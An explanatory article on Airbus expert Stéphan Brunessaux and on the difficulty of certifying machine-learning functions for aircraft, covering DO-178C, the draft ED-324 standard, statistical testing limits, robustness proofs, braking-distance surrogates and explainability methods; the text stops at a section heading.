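# Stéphan Brunessaux on certifiable and trustworthy machine learning in aviation

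## Who Stéphan Brunessaux is and what he has said in public

Stéphan Brunessaux has been Senior Expert in Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics at Airbus Defence and Space, the Airbus division that builds military aircraft, drones and spacecraft. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, gives this title in an undated directory entry, *Stéphan Brunessaux*, and places him at Élancourt, near Paris. He sat on the expert group that drafted the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI, and in 2020 he spoke and wrote briefly about how his company uses AI. His field touches on the difficult problem of how a manufacturer can show an aviation authority that software which learned its behaviour from examples is safe enough to fly.

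Machine learning (ML) means building a function by fitting a model to example data instead of writing its rules by hand. To build a program that recognises runways, for example, engineers collect many pictures, mark the runway in each, and use an algorithm to adjust the model's internal numbers until its output matches the marks.

Certification is an authority's formal finding that an aircraft or system meets the safety rules that apply to it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies civil aircraft in the EU, and national military authorities generally certify military aircraft.

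Trustworthy AI is a broader aim that includes safety, robustness, explainability, security and human oversight. Robustness means that a system still behaves acceptably when its inputs are disturbed, whether naturally or by an attacker. Explainability is the ability to give people understandable and relevant information about how an ML application reaches its results.

The division's view of certification matters because it builds aircraft in which a model's error can kill people, for example when the model steers a drone or helps to land a transport aircraft. A manufacturer that cannot prove such a model safe has to leave it out of the aircraft or confine it to giving advice. Meanwhile, there is demand for AI in defence. On 10 December 2025, Airbus (2025) announced that the French defence procurement agency had awarded Airbus Defence and Space a framework contract worth up to €50 million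 to put AI components into weapons, information, communication and cybersecurity systems of the French armed forces. The contract covers information systems, which are quite different from flight controls.

### Career and committee work

Brunessaux's early published work was in symbolic AI rather than machine learning. In 2010, he worked for the defence and security arm of EADS, now Airbus. *Plateforme et ontologie de scénarios pour l'aide à la veille stratégique*, which he published that year with Bondu and other colleagues, presents a software platform for strategic monitoring of open sources. The platform used an ontology, a formal map of concepts and the relations between them. People write these concepts down and others can read and dispute them, whereas a trained neural network gives an assessor nothing as easy to read.

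By 2020 he had some standing among French AI researchers. According to ActuIA (2020), a French AI news site, he co-chaired a conference on practical applications of AI with Amal El Fallah-Seghrouchni of the computer science laboratory LIP6. The conference was part of the French AI community's annual gathering, which moved online because of the pandemic.

His policy work began earlier. "Stéphan Brunessaux, Airbus" appears in the list of members in the draft ethics guidelines issued on 18 December 2018 by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG). The group's 52 experts came from companies, universities, trade unions and consumer bodies. They gave trustworthy AI two components, "ethical purpose" (respect for fundamental rights, regulation and core principles) and technical robustness and reliability. From these they derived ten requirements, including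 accountability, data governance, human oversight, robustness, safety and transparency, and they drew up a list of questions for developers to ask themselves.

An aviation engineer would recognise several of the questions for developers: which forms of attack the system is vulnerable to, how they gathered and selected the data for training and testing, and whether they have defined and tested a fall-back plan in case the system gives wrong results or becomes unavailable. Other questions, on consent to the use of personal data or on fairness between groups, have little bearing on an aircraft's guidance. The group meant to adapt the list to four cases, none of them specific to aviation: medical diagnosis and treatment, autonomous driving and moving, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement.

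The draft list includes questions about how developers measure reliability and accuracy, but it sets no figure that they must reach. According to the European Commission, the group presented the final version in July 2020, after a pilot phase, as a checklist for self-assessment. A developer can complete it alone, whereas certification requires an outside authority to examine and accept the evidence, which requires some agreement on how much evidence is enough.

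Fifty-two people with very different interests produced the draft guidelines, and no passage carries Brunessaux's name, so it would be a mistake to read them as his own opinions. His membership shows that he took part in the European discussion of trustworthy AI while participants were settling its vocabulary, but not which side he took on any point.

### Statements on AI and certification

Brunessaux's only known public statements on certifying AI are in two short documents from 2020: the slides of a talk and an article he signed with a colleague.

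He gave the talk on 8 October 2020 at the Forum Industriel de l'Intelligence Artificielle, an online event run by the French Association for Artificial Intelligence (AfIA). The forum's theme was the law. CEIPI, an intellectual-property institute that sent a speaker, lists the topics in its notice *Presentation by Jean-Marc Deltorn at the 5th Industrial Forum on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) as the effect of EU data protection rules on algorithms, rights and contracts, and governance and regulation. Brunessaux's deck, *Artificial Intelligence @ Airbus Defence and Space* (2020), has six slides, including the title and a closing thank-you. The other four carry the footer "Company Confidential", although AfIA has the deck on its public website.

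He first sorts the division's AI into four groups. Computer vision is the high-level understanding of images and video, such as recognising an object or restoring a damaged picture. Pattern recognition and anomaly detection is the search for repeating patterns, and departures from them, in data such as time series. Natural language understanding and processing uses human language as input or output; his examples are knowledge extraction, conversational assistance and sentiment analysis. Decision making, "including Autonomy", ranges from mission planning and scheduling to robotics and swarming, the coordinated movement of many vehicles.

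The same slide lists uses of AI that have very different certification needs, but it doesn't mark the difference. Some concern data on the ground, such as the analysis of readings from spacecraft. Others concern guidance, navigation and control, or autonomy on board. A model that feeds an aircraft's guidance needs airworthiness approval and has to be right at the moment of use, whereas one that helps an analyst search satellite images needs no such approval, and the analyst has time to check its output. The list also includes "Reliability, Safety, Security", the deck's only mention of safety. Because the list is of uses of AI, this entry probably refers to using AI to keep other systems safe, for example by spotting a failing part, and not to the safety of the AI itself.

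Certification comes in on the third slide, "Cooperation landscape". Brunessaux lists eleven committees on which the division had representatives:

| Reach, as the slide gives it | Committees |
|---|---|
| Europe | AI HLEG; WG-114 of the aviation standards body EUROCAE; the AI experts group of the aerospace and defence association ASD; the AI task force of the European Organisation for Security |
| United States | G-34 of the engineering society SAE |
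| Germany | The AI working committee of the standards institute DIN |
| United Kingdom | The AI working group of the British Business Federation Authority |
| France | The Manifest for Artificial Intelligence; an AI working group of the land-defence manufacturers' association GICAT; the data science and AI hub of Systematic Paris-Region; AfIA's industrial college |

Only WG-114 and G-34, which are jointly writing the industry standard for ML in aviation, deal specifically with aircraft. Manufacturers commonly help write the standards that authorities later accept as a way of meeting the rules. A company that takes part learns early what evidence it will have to produce and can object to demands it thinks unworkable. The slide doesn't show what the division argued for. Its caption refers to the company's representation, so it doesn't establish that Brunessaux himself sat on every committee.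 The 2018 member list confirms that he sat on the AI HLEG, but there is no such confirmation for WG-114 and G-34.

Under a separate caption on the division's involvement in AI certification, he gives one example, a project called KIEZ4-0, which he describes as "European Certification of AI for Aeronautics". He doesn't discuss its methods or results.

The fourth slide has the heading "Examples of AI activities in Airbus DS" and no text beneath it. On the fifth, Brunessaux concludes that the division is "fully committed in the integration of AI in its products and systems" and is building an "AI-driven culture". His two reasons are greater efficiency in operations and systems, and new services. The division relies on an "AI accelerator", a DataLab and innovation platforms, which connect the teams working on AI, and on a wide network of outside partners. He does not mention certification or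 safety again. This is a noticeable gap for a company that cannot put a critical function into service without approval, though few readers would expect an engineering argument on the closing slide of a company overview.

The deck is good evidence that in 2020 the division pursued certification through committees and joint projects. It does not explain how to certify an ML function or make any argument about assurance, the work of showing that a system is fit for its purpose. The words "robustness" and "explainability" do not appear. However, the slides don't record what Brunessaux said, and he may well have discussed these matters aloud, particularly because the audience had come to hear about regulation.

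He had gone somewhat further three months before, in an article on AI at Airbus that he wrote with Romaric Redon for AfIA's *Bulletin No 109* (2020). Most of the article, which is a little over a page long, is a confident account of progress. They write that Airbus has moved beyond pilot projects to large-scale use of AI in predictive maintenance, in extracting information from satellite images and in intelligence work. They also list what they call world firsts: automatic refuelling in flight, a virtual assistant aboard the International Space Station, and vision-based taxiing, take-off and landing, which Airbus demonstrated on an A350 airliner.

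Redon and Brunessaux then write that many problems remain open, above all in critical applications, which require new methods, algorithms and architectures to guarantee trustworthy AI. This sentence is the closest thing to a technical position that Brunessaux has put his name to. It implies that existing methods do not suffice for critical applications. The word "architectures" also suggests that the two did not expect a better-trained model to solve the problem alone, and that part of the answer might lie in the design of the system around it, though they do not spell this out. They also do not connect the open problem with the A350 flights mentioned a few lines earlier, but the two are related. A demonstration in which an aircraft lands itself by camera shows that the function can work, but an authority needs grounds to believe that it will keep working in conditions the demonstration did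 not cover.

The article is also more specific than the slides about where Airbus wants such functions. The aim is "qualified" components of trustworthy AI that can be used on board to guarantee and increase safety in new products. Redon and Brunessaux name single-pilot aircraft, autonomous flight in cities, and SCAF, the European future combat air system. A single-pilot airliner has no second pilot to catch the first one's mistakes, and an autonomous air taxi has nobody at the controls, so some of the confidence that regulators now place in a crew has to come from proof about the software.

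They point to partners for the research itself. Airbus has a leading part in ANITI, an AI institute in Toulouse, and works with French and Canadian partners in DEEL (Dependable, Certifiable & Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Critical Systems). The article refers to explainability, and uses a form of the word "certify", only in that project's name. Redon and Brunessaux do not say what an explanation should contain, who it should serve, or how an authority might assess it.

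Pierre Feillet of IBM, who edited the group of articles for AfIA, gave a fuller statement on both robustness and explainability in the same issue. He wrote in his introduction that an industrial AI system must keep performing in degraded conditions, with noisy images or incomplete data. He added that a company must be able to explain and justify what an AI component does, and to disengage it and return to a simpler back-up method when necessary. These are Feillet's own criteria for industrial AI in general, not a statement by Brunessaux, though Brunessaux may have agreed with them.

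## Why machine learning does not fit the usual proof of safety

Redon and Brunessaux wrote in 2020 that critical applications of AI need new methods, but they did not explain what is wrong with the old ones. For software aboard civil aircraft, the established method is DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), a 2011 standard that both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept as a way of meeting their rules. It works well for handwritten software, but it depends on tracing the reasoning from what the aircraft needs to each line of code, and in a neural network this tracing fails at several points.

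### How authorities approve ordinary software

Safety engineers first list the ways each function of the aircraft could fail and judge how bad each failure would be, from "catastrophic" to "no safety effect". The worst failure a piece of software could cause determines its assurance level, from A for catastrophic down to E for no effect. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) gives passenger entertainment as an example of level E. At higher levels, the developer has to meet more objectives, and people who did not do the work have to check more of it.

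The developer then writes down what the software must do, in increasing detail. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, describe three layers. System requirements give the overall purpose, high-level requirements add safety and architecture, and low-level requirements are detailed enough to guide the programmer. Engineers link each requirement to the design and code that implement it and the tests that check it, so an assessor can trace any line of code back to the requirement behind it.

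Engineers first derive tests from the requirements, using both normal and abnormal inputs. They then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. Code that no test reached indicates that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there. The strictest measure, which applies at level A, is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). It requires tests to show that each condition in every decision can change the outcome by itself.

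All this is called development assurance. It is planned, documented work to show that developers have removed errors in requirements, design and code, with more rigour where those errors could do more harm. In a talk summarised by the Collège de France, Gérard Ladier of Airbus reported that the A320, whose software was developed under the standard's previous version, had flown more than 50 million hours with no software bug detected in flight.

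### An altitude alert and a runway detector

An altitude alert, for example, warns the crew when the aircraft strays from its selected altitude. A high-level requirement might be that the alert sounds when the aircraft is more than 200 feet from that altitude and is not in a commanded climb or descent. The low-level requirement would then be to subtract the selected altitude from the actual one, drop the sign, compare the result with 200 and check whether the crew has commanded a climb or descent. The code takes a few lines, and a reviewer can trace each one to a requirement.

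The decision has two conditions, so three tests are enough for MC/DC. The alert sounds in one test, and changing a single condition silences it in each of the other two. Tests at 199 and 201 feet check the limit. If the programmer typed 2,000 instead of 200, the test at 201 feet would fail and the reviewer would know which line to correct.

For a function that finds the runway in a camera image during the approach, the team can still write a high-level requirement. For example, the function must find the runway in 98% of images taken within three nautical miles of it, in daylight and good visibility, on paved runways with standard markings. The limits on distance, light, visibility and runway type form the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which an ML function has to work.

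The problem arises with the low-level requirements. Nobody can write a rule, in terms of pixels, for what a runway looks like, which is why ML is used. Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021), in *EUROCAE WG114*, gave pedestrian detection as an example of the same difficulty. The team's marked images have to take the place of the low-level requirements. But ten thousand pictures of dry runways do not specify what the output should be for a wet one that reflects the sky, and a reviewer has no written requirement that would reveal the omission.

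A careful ODD helps the team decide what to photograph, but it is hard to complete. Ten conditions with five settings each give almost ten million combinations. Luettig and colleagues add that engineers may leave assumptions undocumented, and that a model's performance depends more on its data than on the boundary in the specification. If the written domain permits snow banks beside the runway but the training images contain none, the detector is untested in conditions that its specification allows.

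Traceability also fails, because training adjusts all the network's internal numbers, or weights, together, and no single weight is there to recognise the painted threshold or the edge lights. A reviewer who finds a weight of 0.0173 cannot tell which requirement it serves, or whether 0.0174 would be wrong. In ordinary software, developers must justify or remove any code that cannot be traced to a requirement, but none of the network's weights can be traced to one.

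Coverage then loses most of its value, because the program that runs the network is short and performs much the same multiplications and additions for every picture. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can produce 100% coverage. One photograph of an empty field might achieve this without showing that the detector can find a runway. Counting the neurons that the tests activate does not solve the problem either. Luettig and colleagues point to studies in which neuron coverage did not amount to coverage of the network's behaviour.

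A developer could therefore meet the coverage objective and learn almost nothing from it. The DEEL project's *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) likewise warns that even where existing standards can apply to ML, following them may not achieve the purpose of certification.

Engineers cannot work out beforehand what a trained network will do with an image that nobody has tried. Randomness is not the cause, because a trained network that no longer changes can give the same output every time it receives the same image, although EUROCAE's *WG-114* page refers to the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI systems.

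### What testing can prove

If reasoning from requirement to code is no longer possible, the natural alternative is to test the detector on a very large number of images. Simple arithmetic shows how much such testing can prove.

Suppose that a function fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, the tester needs enough failure-free trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

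(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. To support a claim that the model misses fewer than one in 10,000 images, the team needs about 30,000 images without a miss.

That is practical, but the images must be independent and must resemble what the aircraft will encounter in service. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second records 1,800 in a one-minute approach, so 17 approaches would yield more than 30,000 pictures, but most would be near-copies of one another. Even with only one miss in 10,000 images, a detector that examines ten images a second would miss the runway between three and four times an hour. Later images can make up for an isolated miss, but low sun that hides the runway in one image will probably hide it in the next.

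The targets for aircraft systems are much stricter. The FAA's guidance for large aeroplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), relates the permitted probability of a failure to its severity. The table shows the usual figures and the failure-free testing that would support them.

| Worst effect of the failure | Software level | Permitted rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence |
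|---|---|---|---|
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

A hundred airliners each flying 3,000 hours a year would accumulate 300,000 hours annually. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to reach three billion hours, and any change to the software would restart the count. Even the A320's 50 million hours support only a failure rate below about 6 in 100 million flight hours, and only if every software revision in that time is ignored.

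The same calculation applies to hand-written software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written for NASA in 1993, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers would wait more than a million years, on average, for one copy to fail, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They also considered fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. For six experimental programs, finding the last bug that mattered would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Running several separately written versions did not solve the problem, because nobody could show that the versions would fail independently.

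Aviation does not assign software a failure probability as it does for a pump or a sensor, because software faults are present from the first day rather than caused by wear. Butler and Finelli write that software is "either correct or incorrect" with respect to its specification, and that its errors look random only because the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably. Authorities therefore judge how carefully the software was written. In response to an Airbus comment on a 2016 rule proposal, EASA explained that for development errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" becomes a level of confidence in the development assurance process.

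Aviation relies on a disciplined process because testing can never be enough for its most critical software. Machine learning weakens that process, so developers have to rely more on testing.

### The standard that WG-114 and G-34 are writing

WG-114 and G-34, two of the committees on Brunessaux's 2020 slide, have worked on this problem together since 2019. By February 2021 they had more than 500 participants, including EASA and the FAA, and Christophe Gabreau of Airbus was co-chair of WG-114. Their first joint publication, issued by SAE as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), is a "statement of concerns". It covers the difficulties with specification, traceability and unintended behaviour described above, as well as the sufficiency of training data, explainability, and the problem of connecting a component with statistical performance to conventional systems. The committees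 concluded that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own.

The committee's answer is a development lifecycle for ML, the core of the future standard ED-324 / ARP6983. Gabreau and colleagues explained that, to design it, the committee would list the errors that could enter at each step in building a model, work out the worst credible effect of each error, and write an objective to prevent or catch it. In the runway example, someone might label a taxiway as a runway, and an objective for checking labels would address that error.

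The lifecycle applies to an ML constituent, the committee's term for one or more models and the data processing they need, assured as a single unit. Engineers write requirements for the constituent, collect and check the data, train the model, and verify it. They then turn it into software or hardware for the aircraft, where DO-178C and its hardware equivalent still apply. Each of these two stages is drawn as a V, so the committee calls the whole lifecycle a W.

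The handover between the stages needs care because the model is trained on powerful computers but runs on much smaller ones aboard the aircraft. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) proposes a definition of what it means to preserve the model through this transfer. It starts from an exact description of the trained model, which omits details that matter only in training, such as the learning rate. Programmers can trace their code to that description, which restores the lower part of the chain. The gap between the original requirement and the model's weights remains, and the committee relies on learning assurance (controls over data, training and verification) to cover it.

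Written requirements still matter in this scheme. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) applies both stages to a model that estimates a helicopter's weight. Earlier work on the same estimator followed EASA's guidance alone and did not detail the requirements for the system and its ML constituent. The engineers needed those requirements when they came to verify the implementation.

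In their August 2025 presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324*, SAE International and EUROCAE restricted the first issue of the standard to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment, at level C or below. Freezing the model means that the version in flight is the one the authority examined. But a frozen model does not adapt as the world changes, and updating it can trigger a new round of certification.

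In the same presentation, the committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or neither. A detector that may miss 2% of runways can still be correct if its requirement tolerates those misses. The safety case then depends on what the rest of the aircraft does when the detector misses a runway.

In 2021 the committee planned to publish the first issue of ED-324 in 2022. A ballot that closed in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and the target moved to June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports with worked examples and reports on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, are due in mid-2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on even initial guidance for levels A and B.

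### How far existing methods are enough

Some engineers think that the search for new methods has gone too far. Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, told a business aviation conference, "I don't think we need to reinvent assurance" (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). Ford argued that engineers should verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on the safety of the system, whatever technique it uses. A pilot does not care whether a neural network or conventional code produces the answer, as long as it works and gives a warning when it fails.

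Ford's company, Collins, has an example that supports this. It built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins described the network's design, ODD, training data and test results to the FAA. After working together for more than a year, the two agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, write that the network had to meet the full rigour of its assigned level.

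The case is convincing for functions of that kind, but the reasons do not extend far beyond them. The network is at level D, where, according to Luettig and colleagues, a developer may need to provide assurance only for high-level requirements. Level D software therefore does not need most of the links that a neural network breaks. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) examines the DO-178C objectives and reaches a similar conclusion, that ML can satisfy those for level D despite "major incompatibilities" with traditional development. The network can also be checked against the older algorithm, and a pilot can reject poor advice.

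A runway detector that guides a landing has none of these advantages. No formula gives the right answer for every image, the possible images are too varied to enumerate, and an error close to the ground may leave no time to correct it. Verifying the function by its behaviour, as Ford proposes, then requires statistical evidence, and the number of trials needed quickly becomes impossible to run.

The FAA's position lies between the two camps. It prefers to use existing processes until they prove inadequate, and it has criticised the draft ED-324 for emphasising the development process over evaluation of the finished model, a criticism close to Ford's view. Yet the FAA also writes, on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". Within Collins, too, Kirov, in *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*,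 expects an important role for formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish properties of a model.

ML might be used in more critical functions if it is surrounded with conventional safeguards. At the conference where Ford spoke, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation described layers of hardware and software that detect a fault in the model, alert the pilot and fall back to a safe mode. This can work when the safeguard can check the model against independent data, such as a satellite position that shows roughly where the runway should be, but it is much harder without such data. One of the three uses of ML that Durand listed for Joby is navigation without GPS, where the satellite position is not available to check the model's answer. Luettig and colleagues caution that a model's own confidence score can be unreliable on unfamiliar data, and that engineers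 cannot yet prove that two models will fail independently.

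## What robustness and explainability require of a model

Even when a runway detector has safeguards around it, it is still necessary to know how the detector itself behaves. Brunessaux's slides do not cover this subject, but Romaric Redon, who wrote the 2020 article with him, discussed it a year later at the same forum. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in AIRBUS*, Redon (2021) treated robustness and explainability as separate problems and listed open questions under each.

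### Robustness in a small case

A model is locally robust at an input x if its output stays the same for every input within a chosen distance ε of x. For a classifier f, this means:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Distance here is the largest change in any single value, so ε = 0.1 allows every value to shift by up to 0.1 at once.

Suppose a toy detector has two inputs, a and b, and answers "runway" when the score 2a − b is positive. The input (0.6, 0.5) scores 0.7. If each value may shift by up to 0.1, the worst case is a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, which scores 0.4, so the answer is still "runway". If each may shift by up to 0.25, the worst case is a = 0.35 and b = 0.75, which scores −0.05, so the answer can change. In general, the worst score for shifts of up to ε is 0.7 − 3ε, so the detector is robust at this input to shifts of up to about 0.23.

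Images are more fragile because many small changes add up. Suppose a score is the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction reduces the score can lower it by 1 without visibly changing any pixel. Random noise of the same size typically moves the score by only about 0.01, because most of the changes cancel out. A detector can therefore pass a test on images with random noise and still fail on images that an attacker has altered by the same amount.

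When the output is a number, such as a distance, engineers ask that it change by less than a set amount. According to the *MLEAP Final Report* by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, EASA uses "stability" for ordinary inputs and "robustness" for adverse ones, while international standards tend to call both "robustness".

### Generalisation and unfamiliar inputs

A robust model can still be wrong: a detector that outputs "runway" for every image is perfectly robust but useless. Generalisation is how well a trained model performs on inputs from its intended domain that it did not see in training. It is usually measured as an average, whereas local robustness concerns the worst case near one input. A detector could find the runway in 98% of new images and still be vulnerable to attack on most of them.

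Detecting inputs outside the training data is a separate task. A monitor compares the incoming image with the training data and raises an alarm if they differ too much, whatever the model's answer. Redon distinguishes this from checking whether the input falls within the operational design domain. The two checks can give different results, as with the snow banks, which the written domain permits but the training images don't include.

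The most systematic evidence on these properties comes from MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), a €1.475 million project that the EU funded and EASA initiated. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the verification company Numalis ran it from May 2022 to May 2024, and the conclusions are theirs, not EASA's. They tried methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and helping drones avoid collisions.

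The partners wanted to measure the data's completeness (whether it covers the whole domain) and representativeness (whether its proportions match those in service). They reviewed more than 80 references, and none of the methods they tested measured either property directly. An expert had to interpret every result. The two aims can also conflict. Adding altered copies of the damage photographs made the data denser but less representative, according to the closing slides that EASA (2024) published.

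Those photographs included 3,659 training images of dents but only 28 of lightning strikes, with three more strikes for testing. The detector reached 61.91% accuracy on dents and 41% on lightning strikes, against a target of 95%. In the speech task, Airbus's model did very well on Airbus's own recordings, which came from a few French airports, but poorly on recordings from elsewhere in Europe. Testing it only on recordings from those French airports would not have revealed the problem.

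The partners also computed generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on the gap between a model's measured error and its true error. Galibert and colleagues report precise bounds for moderately sized networks, but inconclusive ones for deep networks. A bound can be correct but useless, for example if it allows for 100% error. The inconclusive results matter because the networks that process camera images are usually deep.

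### From attacks to proofs

In 2021 Redon reported that attackers could fool a model on up to 96% of inputs with changes too small to see. In his example, adding a faint pattern to a picture of an aircraft changed the model's answer to "not an aircraft". Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set with their correct labels, cut the attacks' success rate to 34%. Redon names neither the model nor the dataset, so the figures illustrate the problem at the time but don't show how vulnerable vision systems are today.

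The lower figure means only that a particular attack failed on 66% of inputs, and a better attack might succeed on some of those. An attack can show that a model is fragile at an input, but showing that it is robust there takes a proof covering every permitted change. Engineers have since made most of their documented progress on such proofs.

One common method replaces each input with an interval and carries the intervals through the network. In the toy detector with shifts of 0.1, a lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and b between 0.4 and 0.6, so the score must lie between 0.4 and 1.0, and no attack of that size can succeed. The method never misses a real danger, but it can raise false alarms because it does not track how values depend on one another. For a − a, it gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2, although the answer is always 0.

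Urban, in *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, demonstrates this on a toy network for runway-overrun warnings. The network has six inputs, including weight, speed and wind, and two outputs, for landing and going around. Urban wants to prove that one output always exceeds the other over a given range of inputs. Interval analysis puts the difference between −6,171 and 5,000, which raises an alarm because the range includes zero. The alarm is false because the intervals allow two of the network's internal values to reach their maximum together, which cannot happen for any input. Urban then turns to a more precise method that tracks the formulas connecting the values but requires more computation.

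MLEAP's results on an image classifier show how quickly such proofs can fail. The classifier detects craters in greyscale images from space and is more than 95% accurate. The partners tried to prove that its output would not change if every pixel's value changed slightly, and used two kinds of geometric shape, zonotopes and polytopes, to enclose the possible values.

| Permitted shift in every pixel | Proved stable with zonotopes | Proved stable with polytopes |
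|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 1,129 of 1,312 images | 1,212 of 1,312 images |
| ±2 | 72 of 1,312 images | 157 of 1,312 images |

The partners left open whether the classifier is fragile at ±2 or the method is too coarse. They proposed searching for successful attacks on the unproved images, which would help settle the question. Their figures aren't directly comparable with Redon's, because he counted inputs where an attack worked and they counted inputs where no attack can work. The proofs are also local, so any image outside the 1,312 needs its own proof.

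It is possible to prove much more about small networks with few inputs. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian (2019) proved that networks giving either horizontal or vertical manoeuvres were safe as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within set limits. With looser limits, potentially unsafe encounters appeared.

Researchers have started to verify the whole loop of image, network and vehicle in camera-based systems. They replace the camera with a second network that generates a picture for each position, so the proof covers generated pictures and not real ones. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that, for a car's emergency braking system, one method took about 125 GPU-hours to guarantee 390 starting states and another took 374 to guarantee 5,739. The system had only two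 dimensions, distance and speed, and computing time could grow exponentially with more dimensions. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) studies this braking problem again, along with an aircraft taxiing by camera, and still considers the braking problem open.

### A network that estimates braking distance

A system that warns pilots of a runway overrun must estimate how far the aircraft will roll. Airbus has detailed physical models for this, but they need too much memory and computing time to run on board, so engineers train a small neural network, called a surrogate, to approximate them. An overestimate may cause an unnecessary go-around, while an underestimate may put the aircraft off the end of the runway, so to be safe the surrogate must never underestimate the distance.

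*Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) presented a statistical way to get close to this. The Airbus team trained networks on 544,000 examples. An ordinary network underestimated the distance about 55% of the time, as expected, since training for accuracy leaves errors on both sides. The team then added a fixed amount to every estimate, chosen so that none was too short on 181,000 further examples. This guaranteed that at most 4 estimates in 10,000 would be too short, with a one-in-a-billion risk that an unlucky sample had made the guarantee false. The mean squared error rose from 5.3 to 94, even though the team had trained the network to limit the loss of accuracy.

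The guarantee holds only if landings in service resemble the examples. If errors cluster on short, wet runways and an airline flies mostly to those, that airline's error rate could be much higher.

A formal proof avoids this dependence by covering every input in the domain. Engineers can bound the network's output with intervals or a finer method, but the physical model is a black box that they can only run at chosen points. They therefore use the fact that a faster aircraft needs more room to stop. If the network's lowest estimate across a range of speeds exceeds the true distance at the top speed, then the network's estimates exceed the true distance throughout the range.

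Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, built this idea into the training. Ducoffe gives a typical error (root mean square) of 3.3 for an ordinary network and 445.7 for the guaranteed one, more than a hundred times as much. In the statistical experiment, the same measure rose only about fourfold. A warning system with such a large margin might trigger go-arounds when aircraft had ample runway, and go-arounds carry their own risks.

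Ducoffe's team also checked whether the network's estimates are consistent with the physics, meaning that a change that should lengthen the roll never shortens the estimate. An exact check took less than ten hours on a laptop. The same methods scale poorly. When a collision-avoidance network was checked over 304,000 small regions, an approximate method took 15 minutes and proved 74% of the regions safe, while a complete method took 198 hours. Ducoffe also warned of bugs in the verification tools and said there is no assurance that a proved property still holds after the transfer to the aircraft's computer.

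### What an explanation has to do

Redon lists three audiences for explanations but does not set out what each needs. Engineers and authorities want to know before approval whether the model relies on sensible features. For example, a runway detector that has learned to look for mown grass will do badly in a desert, even if it does well in Europe. Pilots have only seconds to decide whether to trust the output, so the message "Runway not confirmed" would help them more than a coloured map of important pixels. Accident investigators need records of the images, the outputs, the alarms and the exact version of the model. If the model is frozen, they can replay the approach and see which changes to the image would have altered the result.

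Redon's slides list two kinds of tool, and these serve the engineers best. A saliency map colours each pixel by how much it matters to the output. Many maps measure this by how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. In the toy detector, this sensitivity is 2 for a and −1 for b.

Such a map can mislead when a score is already at its maximum. Suppose white threshold markings alone are enough to push a detector's score that high. Dimming them slightly doesn't change the score, so the map leaves them blank even though they alone produced it. A map that highlights the runway can also mislead, because it looks right to an engineer but doesn't show whether the detector responded to the markings or to the dark strip of asphalt, which a road also has.

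SHAP divides the difference between the model's score and a reference score among the inputs. It adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the score. If the reference for the toy detector is (0.2, 0.1), a contributes 0.8 and b contributes −0.4, which together account for the rise from 0.3 to 0.7. If the analyst chooses (0.5, 0.5) as the reference instead, b contributes nothing, even though the model and the input are the same. With images, the calculation also involves pictures with parts missing, so the explanation partly reflects how the model handles inputs the camera would never produce.

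### Whether certification needs explanations

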